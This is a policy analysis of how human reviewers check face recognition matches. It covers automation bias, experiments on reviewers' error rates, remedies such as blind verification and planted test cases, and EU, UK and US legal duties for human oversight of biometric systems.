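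Quigley-McBride and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed a procedure for limiting bias. That is reasonable if the procedure makes experts more accurate, but if it doesn't, jurors become more likely to believe the experts' mistakes.

### Adding people who cannot be the culprit

When a reviewer picks the wrong person from a candidate list, usually nobody can tell, because any candidate might be the culprit. In a witness line-up, police know that the fillers are innocent, so they can tell when a witness wrongly picks one. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include similar faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened.

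Picks of these people would help an agency estimate how many other innocent people its reviewers choose. Suppose each list contains 20 candidates from the search and five known-innocent faces, all equally similar to the person in the picture. If reviewers pick a known-innocent face six times in a year, they have probably also picked about

$$6 \times \frac{20}{5} = 24$$

innocent candidates. The estimate depends on the similarity being equal. A database of the dead is likely to be much smaller than a police database, so its closest lookalikes will usually be less convincing, and reviewers will reject them more easily. The agency would then underestimate its errors.

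Research on fingerprints gives the idea some support. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies of such "evidence line-ups" with both novices and fingerprint experts, and say that the method makes people more conservative, which in signal detection theory is a change in the criterion. This protects innocent people but may also make reviewers miss some true matches. Adding faces also makes the list longer, which lowers accuracy.

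Stewart and Kukucka borrow two simpler measures from eyewitness research. One is to remind reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list. The other is to show candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't just pick the most similar face. The reminder is easy to add and is true of every police search. The case for showing one face at a time is less clear, because face-matching studies have had conflicting results on whether people do better with a pair of faces or with an array.

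### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Verification is much less useful if the second reviewer knows what the first one decided. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies in which a colleague's conclusion swayed novices judging fingerprints and shoeprints, and experts judging fingerprints, handwriting and firearms evidence. These studies show why agencies should use blind verification, in which the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's conclusion, but they don't establish how many false face matches a blind second reviewer would catch.

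An agency can easily reveal the first reviewer's answer to the second by accident if it sends lists for verification only when the first reviewer has found a possible match. To avoid this, it has to include some lists on which the first reviewer rejected everyone. For a unit with ten possible matches a week, adding ten rejected lists doubles the verification work, but the second review may also find a wanted person whom the first reviewer missed.

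The same lookalike can still fool both reviewers, even when they work together. Howard and colleagues describe earlier research in which pairs benefited from judging faces together, but the better member's ability limited how well they could do.

### Telling reviewers how often the machine is wrong

Warning reviewers about an algorithm's errors takes little effort, and one experiment with faces seems to support doing so. At the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory in the United States, Barragan and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of faces in which one face wore a digitally added mask. Each pair carried a "same" or "different" label, supposedly from an algorithm. The labels were right only half the time. In the first study, 50 people saw masked pairs with no information about the algorithm's accuracy. In the second, the researchers falsely told 172 people that the algorithm was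 right 95% of the time and 162 that it was right 65% of the time.

| What people were told | Mismatches accepted under "different" | Mismatches accepted under "same" | Gap in criterion between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| 95% accurate | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 65% accurate | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |

The researchers conclude that knowing about possible errors reduced the influence of the labels. The last column supports this, but little of the benefit came from rejecting false matches, which is where a police force would want it. When the machine wrongly labelled two people as the same, volunteers accepted the error 32% of the time after hearing that it was 95% accurate, and 33% of the time after hearing nothing. The gap shrank mainly because volunteers became more willing to overrule a "different" label, including when it was right. Overall accuracy stayed between 67%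 and 70% in both groups that received a figure.

The comparison is also between two studies with different volunteers, and those in the second were slightly more willing to accept mismatches, even in the group without masks or labels. Only the group told that the software was right 65% of the time had a significantly smaller gap than the people told nothing. An agency whose software is right 99% of the time can't honestly tell its reviewers that the figure is 65%.

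In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues tested how an algorithm's stated accuracy affected students who each judged 192 pairs of unmasked faces. The students did significantly better with the algorithm's help than without it when they read that it was 95% accurate or saw no figure, but not when they read that it was 70% accurate. The students' own accuracy did not differ significantly among the three conditions with help.

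Seeing a lower figure may have made people slightly more sceptical. In the published statistical model, when the verdict on a typical pair was wrong, a typical student would be right about 73% of the time after seeing "95%" and 79% after seeing "70%". When the verdict was right, the lower figure would reduce accuracy from about 95% to 94%. These differences could be due to chance. Even if they are real, the small loss would outweigh the gain, because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by about 13 to 1.

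Dror gives another reason to doubt warnings, arguing that knowing about a bias doesn't stop it and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. The masked-face results don't contradict him, since those volunteers learned about the machine's reliability rather than their own bias. A person who hears that advice is only 65% reliable has good reason to give it less weight.

Telling reviewers that "four in ten of last year's leads turned out to be wrong" would warn them better than a single accuracy figure, because the share of false leads also depends on how often the people searched for are in the database. An agency can give this warning only if it keeps track of its leads.

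### Choosing and training reviewers

Reviewers differ so much in ability that choosing them well could matter more than changing what their screens show. In the Berlin study by Ramon and Vowels, the officers who did best on laboratory tests also did better, as a group, on real police images. Selection is therefore one of the few remedies with direct evidence from face identification and from people who do it for work.

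A single test is not enough for selecting reviewers. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people's accuracy did not correlate with their scores on the CFMT+, a difficult test of face memory often used to find super-recognisers. The paper recommends adding tests that are closer to real work and warns against letting people select themselves.

Scores on a short test also partly reflect luck. Suppose 60% of the variation in scores reflects lasting ability. People who score two standard deviations above average will then be, on average, only 1.2 standard deviations above average in ability. Combining two such tests raises the 60% to 75%, so people with an equally high combined score will be, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above average in ability. The extra testing takes only a few hours per person, but an agency may find too few high scorers to review all its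 searches.

Training has a weaker record, with benefits for comparing faces that Stewart and Kukucka describe as small and inconsistent. Some methods work better than others. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate when told to focus on particular facial features. Years of practice may add little, because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right.

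Expertise does not seem to protect people from bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Training is still worthwhile for people who have had none. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a US government audit, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Even a short course could teach these users that a score is not a probability.

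### Planting known errors

An agency can slip cases with known answers into ordinary work and count how many its reviewers get right. This is the most direct way to measure how often they miss an impostor, because agencies rarely find out about the real impostors who get through.

The second experiment by Kokje and colleagues shows why overall accuracy can't replace such a test. 78 volunteers judged three sets of 40 pairs. Mismatches made up 50% of one set, 10% of another and 5% of the third, and an algorithm gave three wrong verdicts in each. The share of mismatches had no significant effect on overall accuracy or on how people responded to wrong verdicts. But people leaned towards "match" in the two sets with few mismatches, although nobody had told them how many to expect.

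Those two sets contained only four and two mismatches, and the researchers couldn't rotate the pairs between sets, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many impostors people miss when impostors are rare. In the 5% set, 29 people beat the algorithm, which was right on 37 of the 40 pairs, but anyone who answered "match" every time would have scored 38 without catching either impostor.

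Measuring how well reviewers catch errors takes many planted cases. If a team catches 80 out of 100, its true rate probably lies between about 71% and 87%. If it catches eight out of ten, the range is about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to judge an individual officer. The cases must also resemble the system's real errors. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the face pairs in their own study would have fooled modern commercial software, so catching those pairs is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch the software's actual false matches.

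Dror and Wertheim's covert test shows that planting test cases among real ones can work with fingerprints. In face recognition, someone has to withdraw the result of a planted search before it reaches a detective, because it could lead to a wrongful arrest. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed would also give them feedback that they don't get from ordinary work.

### Faces or fingerprints, professionals or volunteers

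Much of this advice comes from other fields, and some of the evidence shows only that a problem exists, not that the proposed remedy solves it.

| Remedy | Material in the closest evidence | People tested | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Faces | Volunteers | Effect of the remedy |
| Delaying or hiding scores | Faces | Volunteers | Effect of showing scores |
| Shuffling candidates | Fingerprints | Examiners | Effect of secret shuffling |
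| Removing background facts | Faces and fingerprints | Volunteers and examiners | Harm done by the facts |
| Known-innocent samples | Fingerprints | Novices and examiners | Effect of the remedy |
| Reminders and single faces | Eyewitness line-ups | Mostly volunteers | Effect of the remedy |
| Blind verification | Fingerprints, handwriting, firearms | Novices and examiners | Harm of knowing the first answer |
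| Stating the machine's accuracy | Faces | Volunteers | Effect of the remedy |
| Selecting staff by ability | Faces | Police officers | Whether test results carry over |
| Training | Faces | Volunteers and professionals | Effect of the remedy, with mixed results |
| Planting known cases | Fingerprints | Examiners | Reviewers' errors |

Findings from fingerprint comparison may not apply directly to face comparison. Most people have never compared fingerprints before they train as examiners, whereas everyone has a lifetime's practice with faces and may feel sure of an impression they can't explain. Volunteers also have less at stake than professionals. Kokje and colleagues point to early evidence that people follow wrong advice less often when they have an incentive to be right.

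### Testing the software and its reviewers together

Agencies usually choose an algorithm by its accuracy alone, but what matters to the people it misidentifies is how many false matches get past both the software and the reviewer. If *f* is the number of false matches the software sends for review and *m* is the share that reviewers accept, that number is

$$f \times m.$$

In the test by Edakoth and colleagues, *m* ranged from about 17% to 29% between products at the strictest setting. If those figures held up with more faces, the product at 29% would have to make about 41% fewer false matches than the one at 17% for the same number to get through. A buyer should multiply each product's false matches by its *m* and compare the results, since a poor algorithm with obvious errors can have a low *m* and still do more harm.

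Developers might deliberately lower *m*. Barragan and colleagues suggest building algorithms that make different mistakes from people, so that each can catch the other's errors. An algorithm that occasionally confuses a man with a woman may be easier to supervise than one that only confuses people who look almost identical, provided it doesn't make many more errors.

Current testing standards don't require this comparison. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the main international series on biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, concentrates on the accuracy of algorithms. It gives some coverage to the staff who attend a system, but none to the people who review its matches. Guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for forensic face comparison, defines the reviewer's role. However, it treats the review as separate from the algorithm and concentrates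 on procedure rather than on how well the reviewer and algorithm perform together.

A test of the whole team would use the agency's own software, pictures, staff and time limits. Suppose it runs 1,000 searches, 100 of them for people in the database. The software returns the right record for 95 of those 100 and a wrong candidate for 45 of the other 900. Reviewers then accept 67% of the right records and 21% of the wrong candidates, the rates that Edakoth and colleagues found for true matches and the hardest false matches.

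| | Right leads | False leads | Share of leads that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Software and reviewers | 64 | 9 | 12% |

Review removes 36 false leads and loses 31 correct ones. Testing the software alone would not measure either number, and testing the reviewers on ordinary pairs of faces could give the wrong value for both. The agency could also run half the searches with ranked lists and visible scores, and the other half with shuffled lists and delayed scores, to find out whether the change is worth making with its own staff.

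## Legal duties to have a human review the match

Most laws on biometric systems require a person to take part in the decision but don't expressly require an agency to test its software and reviewers together. They differ greatly in what that person must do. An agency may comply with one law by giving a reviewer the power to overrule the software, while under another, police can't get an arrest warrant until a detective has found evidence other than the face match.

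### Staying aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much.

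A supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many faces a reviewer checks in an hour and how much training they get. The Act separately requires that organisation to choose competent, trained people and support them, but this requirement doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation's duty should also cover the bias, as far as the organisation controls its causes. They also see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat their own duty as one of giving notice, perhaps only in a paragraph of the manual. Such a notice would probably not help much, since a stated accuracy figure barely helped volunteers reject false matches in the experiment with masked faces.

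A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong decision rarely shows that the reviewer deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the system's records, such as the times of decisions. For example, a log might show that a reviewer cleared a list of 50 faces in a minute, an average of 1.2 seconds each.

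They also argue that a court can't call a decision biased without knowing the right answer, which may be impossible to know when the question is whether a hiring process was fair. This is less of a problem with faces, because two pictures either show the same person or don't, and an agency can test reviewers on pairs for which it knows the answer.

### Two people for one identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" an identification before anyone acts on it.

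In the European Commission's examples, software that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera image counts, but a fingerprint check against the card a driver hands over at the roadside does not. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity. The two-person rule therefore does not protect a benefit claimant or a courier whose selfie fails a one-to-one check.

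The Act also leaves unclear how separate the two checks have to be. Article 14 doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer, as in blind verification. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries could be enough to record the checks.

The difference matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, the rates that Edakoth and colleagues found for the hardest false matches and for true matches. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, both will accept

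$$0.21^2 \approx 4\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.67^2 \approx 45\%$$

of false and true matches. If the second always agrees with the first, the figures stay at 21% and 67%. The rule could remove four fifths of the remaining false matches or none of them, and in both cases the log would show two confirmations for every accepted match. When the rule does work, it also loses more true matches.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the second check if they consider it disproportionate. A government could therefore drop the rule for the kind of search that has led to wrongful arrests. A broadcaster that uses face recognition to find a politician in its archive, another of the Commission's examples, would still need two people to confirm the result before acting on it.

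Exempt police forces would still be barred from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the output of a search of recorded images, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)*, which reproduces the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 35* states the same principle for live systems. But an officer who glances at the two pictures and agrees with the software can say that the decision no longer rests solely on its output. Thames Valley Police made a similar argument when they defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest by pointing to their officers' own visual assessment.

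### When the EU duties begin

The oversight duties for biometric systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, published on EUR-Lex, that postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
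| Article 14, for new high-risk biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 14, for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The ban on decisions based solely on a search of recorded images follows the same timetable as Article 14. A police force that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply, unless the design changes significantly.

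The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff who use AI. Organisations must now "support the development" of their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A police force could comply by offering a course, even if some operators finished it still mistaking a similarity score for a probability.

### Decisions with no meaningful human involvement

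Data protection law limits fully automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, with tighter conditions for biometric data used to identify someone. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. An EU directive sets similar limits for police.

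An organisation can't avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam appeal court looked for proof that the reviewers' involvement was more than symbolic. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might cover a contractor's face match that an agency nearly always follows, though the court wasn't considering biometrics.

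The UK started from almost the same rule, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains, and has since relaxed it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which has been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

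The change matters less for biometrics than for many other uses. The National Law Review notes that the stricter regime still applies to special category data, including biometric data used to identify a person. The Act allows police exemptions from the safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an inquiry. A guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, says that when an exemption is used, someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Even so, the person affected may not know about the decision in time to offer an alibi.

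*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office, describes two legal roles for human review in the UK. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a separate duty. The first role can put a person whose case was reviewed at a disadvantage. Suppose software rejects two benefit claimants, and a clerk briefly reviews only one of the cases. The claimant whose case nobody reviewed has a right, under the rules on solely automated decisions, to contest the decision and reach a person. If the clerk's review counts as meaningful, the other claimant has to rely on other law, such as the ordinary right to appeal a benefit decision.

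LOTI advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, cites evidence that organisations don't apply this idea consistently. The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance until 29 May, and ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

An obvious measure is how often reviewers overrule the software, but a low figure doesn't prove that the review is a token gesture. Suppose the software is right about 99.8% of the matches it reports. In a batch of 1,000, the chance that it has made no errors is

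$$0.998^{1000} \approx 13.5\%.$$

If a batch contains no false matches, a perfect reviewer will have the same record as one who approves everything. An agency could distinguish the two by planting false matches in the batch, and the results would give a court much better evidence of how the reviewer performs than a job description would.

### Evidence other than the face

Robert Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit over his wrongful arrest addresses what happened in many of the known cases. According to Eurasia Review, police there may not hold a line-up based on a face match alone. Even if they have other grounds and the witness picks the suspect, they may not seek an arrest warrant based only on the match and the witness's choice. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

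This would have stopped the warrant for Robert Dillon in Florida, which relied on a face match and a line-up based on that match. The settlement also required the department to audit earlier cases in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. But it binds only Detroit's police, and the court can enforce it for only four years.

Even a rule like this can let a weak case through if detectives treat any extra fact as corroboration. In the earlier example, the face match leaves odds of 1 to 100 that the man is the robber. Suppose a detective finds that he owns a jacket like the robber's, as one man in ten does. That fact is independent of his face, but it raises the odds only to 1 to 10, so he is still probably innocent. A supervisor has to ask whether the new evidence came from somewhere other than the match and how many other people it would fit.

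Some US states have put a requirement for other evidence into law:

- Washington's 2020 law forbids police to use a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. When agencies use the technology for decisions with significant effects, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it.
- Virginia's 2022 law forbids police to cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.
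- Maryland's 2024 law allows a match to support probable cause only alongside additional, independently obtained evidence.

Maryland's wording is the clearest of the three about where the other evidence must come from. In Washington, a detective might argue that a witness's choice from a line-up is other evidence, even though the software put the suspect in the line-up. Under Virginia's rule, if the affidavit mentions only the witness's choice, the judge may not learn that a search for lookalikes produced the suspect. A better rule would require police to disclose the match and then show that the other evidence is sufficient without it. Eurasia Review proposes much the same test, which is to ask what would still connect the person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the file.

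Under the Western Australian police force's own policy, a live alert alone is not grounds for an arrest or for using any other police power, so an officer needs another reason even for a compulsory stop. A force can usually change its policy more easily than a parliament can change a law.

### The planned British law and the regulator's audits

Britain has no law specifically about police face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledges that the rules come from a patchwork of common law, data protection, equality and human rights law. A resident of Croydon in south London who wanted to understand live face recognition on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's documents.

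The Home Office consulted on a replacement from December 2025 to February 2026. It proposed a single oversight body that could write codes of practice, investigate misuse and order police forces to comply. More intrusive uses would need approval from a senior officer or an independent body. None of the 17 consultation questions is about how a person should check a match. The closest are about rules against bias, which could cover how staff operate the technology.

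The government then announced that a Police Reform Bill would contain the new framework and create the oversight body. Statewatch's *England* (mid-2026) describes the bill as forthcoming and quotes Big Brother Watch's warning that there is "no guarantee" the law will improve matters. The regulator, the ICO, argues in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that a new framework must build on data protection law instead of replacing it.

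In August 2026 the ICO published the results of its audits of five police forces in England and Wales. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Some concerned best practice, so the total isn't a count of legal breaches. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better training and records, proper sources for images, and checks that the software was accurate and fair.

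These improvements could prevent some of the mistakes described earlier, such as detectives not knowing which picture another force had searched. But the published list does not include measuring how many wrong candidates operators reject. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that the ICO found a "reasonable" level of data protection assurance at Leicestershire Police, which is a judgment about compliance, not about how well anyone compares faces.

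A new law would also need enforcement. The inspectorate found that most forces could not show they were doing even the 1% audit already required.

### A person present or a check that works

The duties look quite different when compared by whether they require an independent check and whether anyone has to measure its results.

| Rule | What it requires | Independent of the face match? | Measurement of the human check |
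|---|---|---|---|
| EU awareness duty | Reviewers able to overrule the system | No | Not expressly |
| EU two-person rule | Two separate confirmations | No, both compare the same faces | Not expressly |
| EU and UK rules on automated decisions | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards | Not necessarily | Not expressly |
| Detroit settlement | Other evidence and a supervisor's review | Yes | Audit of earlier warrant cases |
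| Maryland law | Other evidence obtained independently | Yes | Not expressly |
| Western Australian policy | Grounds other than the alert | Depends on the grounds | Police report wrong alerts |

The police rules on corroboration are the strongest on independence, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires an agency to measure what share of false matches its reviewers catch. Washington's law comes close by requiring agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it for significant decisions, but a test of the software alone would not measure how well reviewers catch its errors.

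The EU could still add tests of human oversight without changing the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement means little unless someone assesses whether the oversight measures work. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could, for example, require an agency to plant known false matches and report how many its reviewers accepted. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to a requirement for effective oversight. That is a good reason to write the test into the standard before the duty begins.

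### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the job the policies give them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify flawed or controversial systems. They also let the agency and the supplier blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

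Face-matching experiments support only part of the first claim. Reviewers miss many false matches, but even the volunteers in the test by Edakoth and colleagues rejected most of the hardest ones. Human review can therefore reduce harm, but it is not reliable enough to excuse a bad system. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

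The British dispute over thresholds shows how the rest of Green's argument can apply. The Home Office answered concerns about biased results partly by pointing out that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. Suppose a force loosens its threshold so that 1,000 searches produce 450 wrong candidates instead of 45, and its reviewers accept 21% of them before and after. The number of wrong leads reaching detectives rises from about 9 to 95. The reviewers are no worse at their job, but each of the 95 files records a reviewer's name and probably not that of the person who changed the threshold.

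Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach. For face recognition, the evidence could come from testing the software and reviewers together, and the agency's leaders would have to answer for the result.

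The best reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A person who loses a benefit or a job needs someone who can listen to an explanation, look at new evidence and change the decision. Software that compares two faces can't consider a time card from an employer 400 miles away. A court can also ask a named official why they ignored such evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may also have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep decisions from shifting to machines.

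This reply justifies giving people an appeal, but not relying on a reviewer to make a poor match safe. An appeal also works only if the person who hears it has the power and information to reverse the decision, which the support staff in the Uber Eats case lacked. The record should include who chose the software and threshold, as well as who accepted the match, to avoid the blame-shifting that Green describes.

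Green's proposal is compatible with a right of appeal, since an agency can test its system before using it and still hear complaints afterwards. How much harm an appeal can undo depends on the decision. A benefit office can keep paying a claimant while an official looks at the documents, but a suspect can usually dispute a face match only after the arrest. The requirement that police find other evidence therefore has to apply before anyone asks for a warrant.
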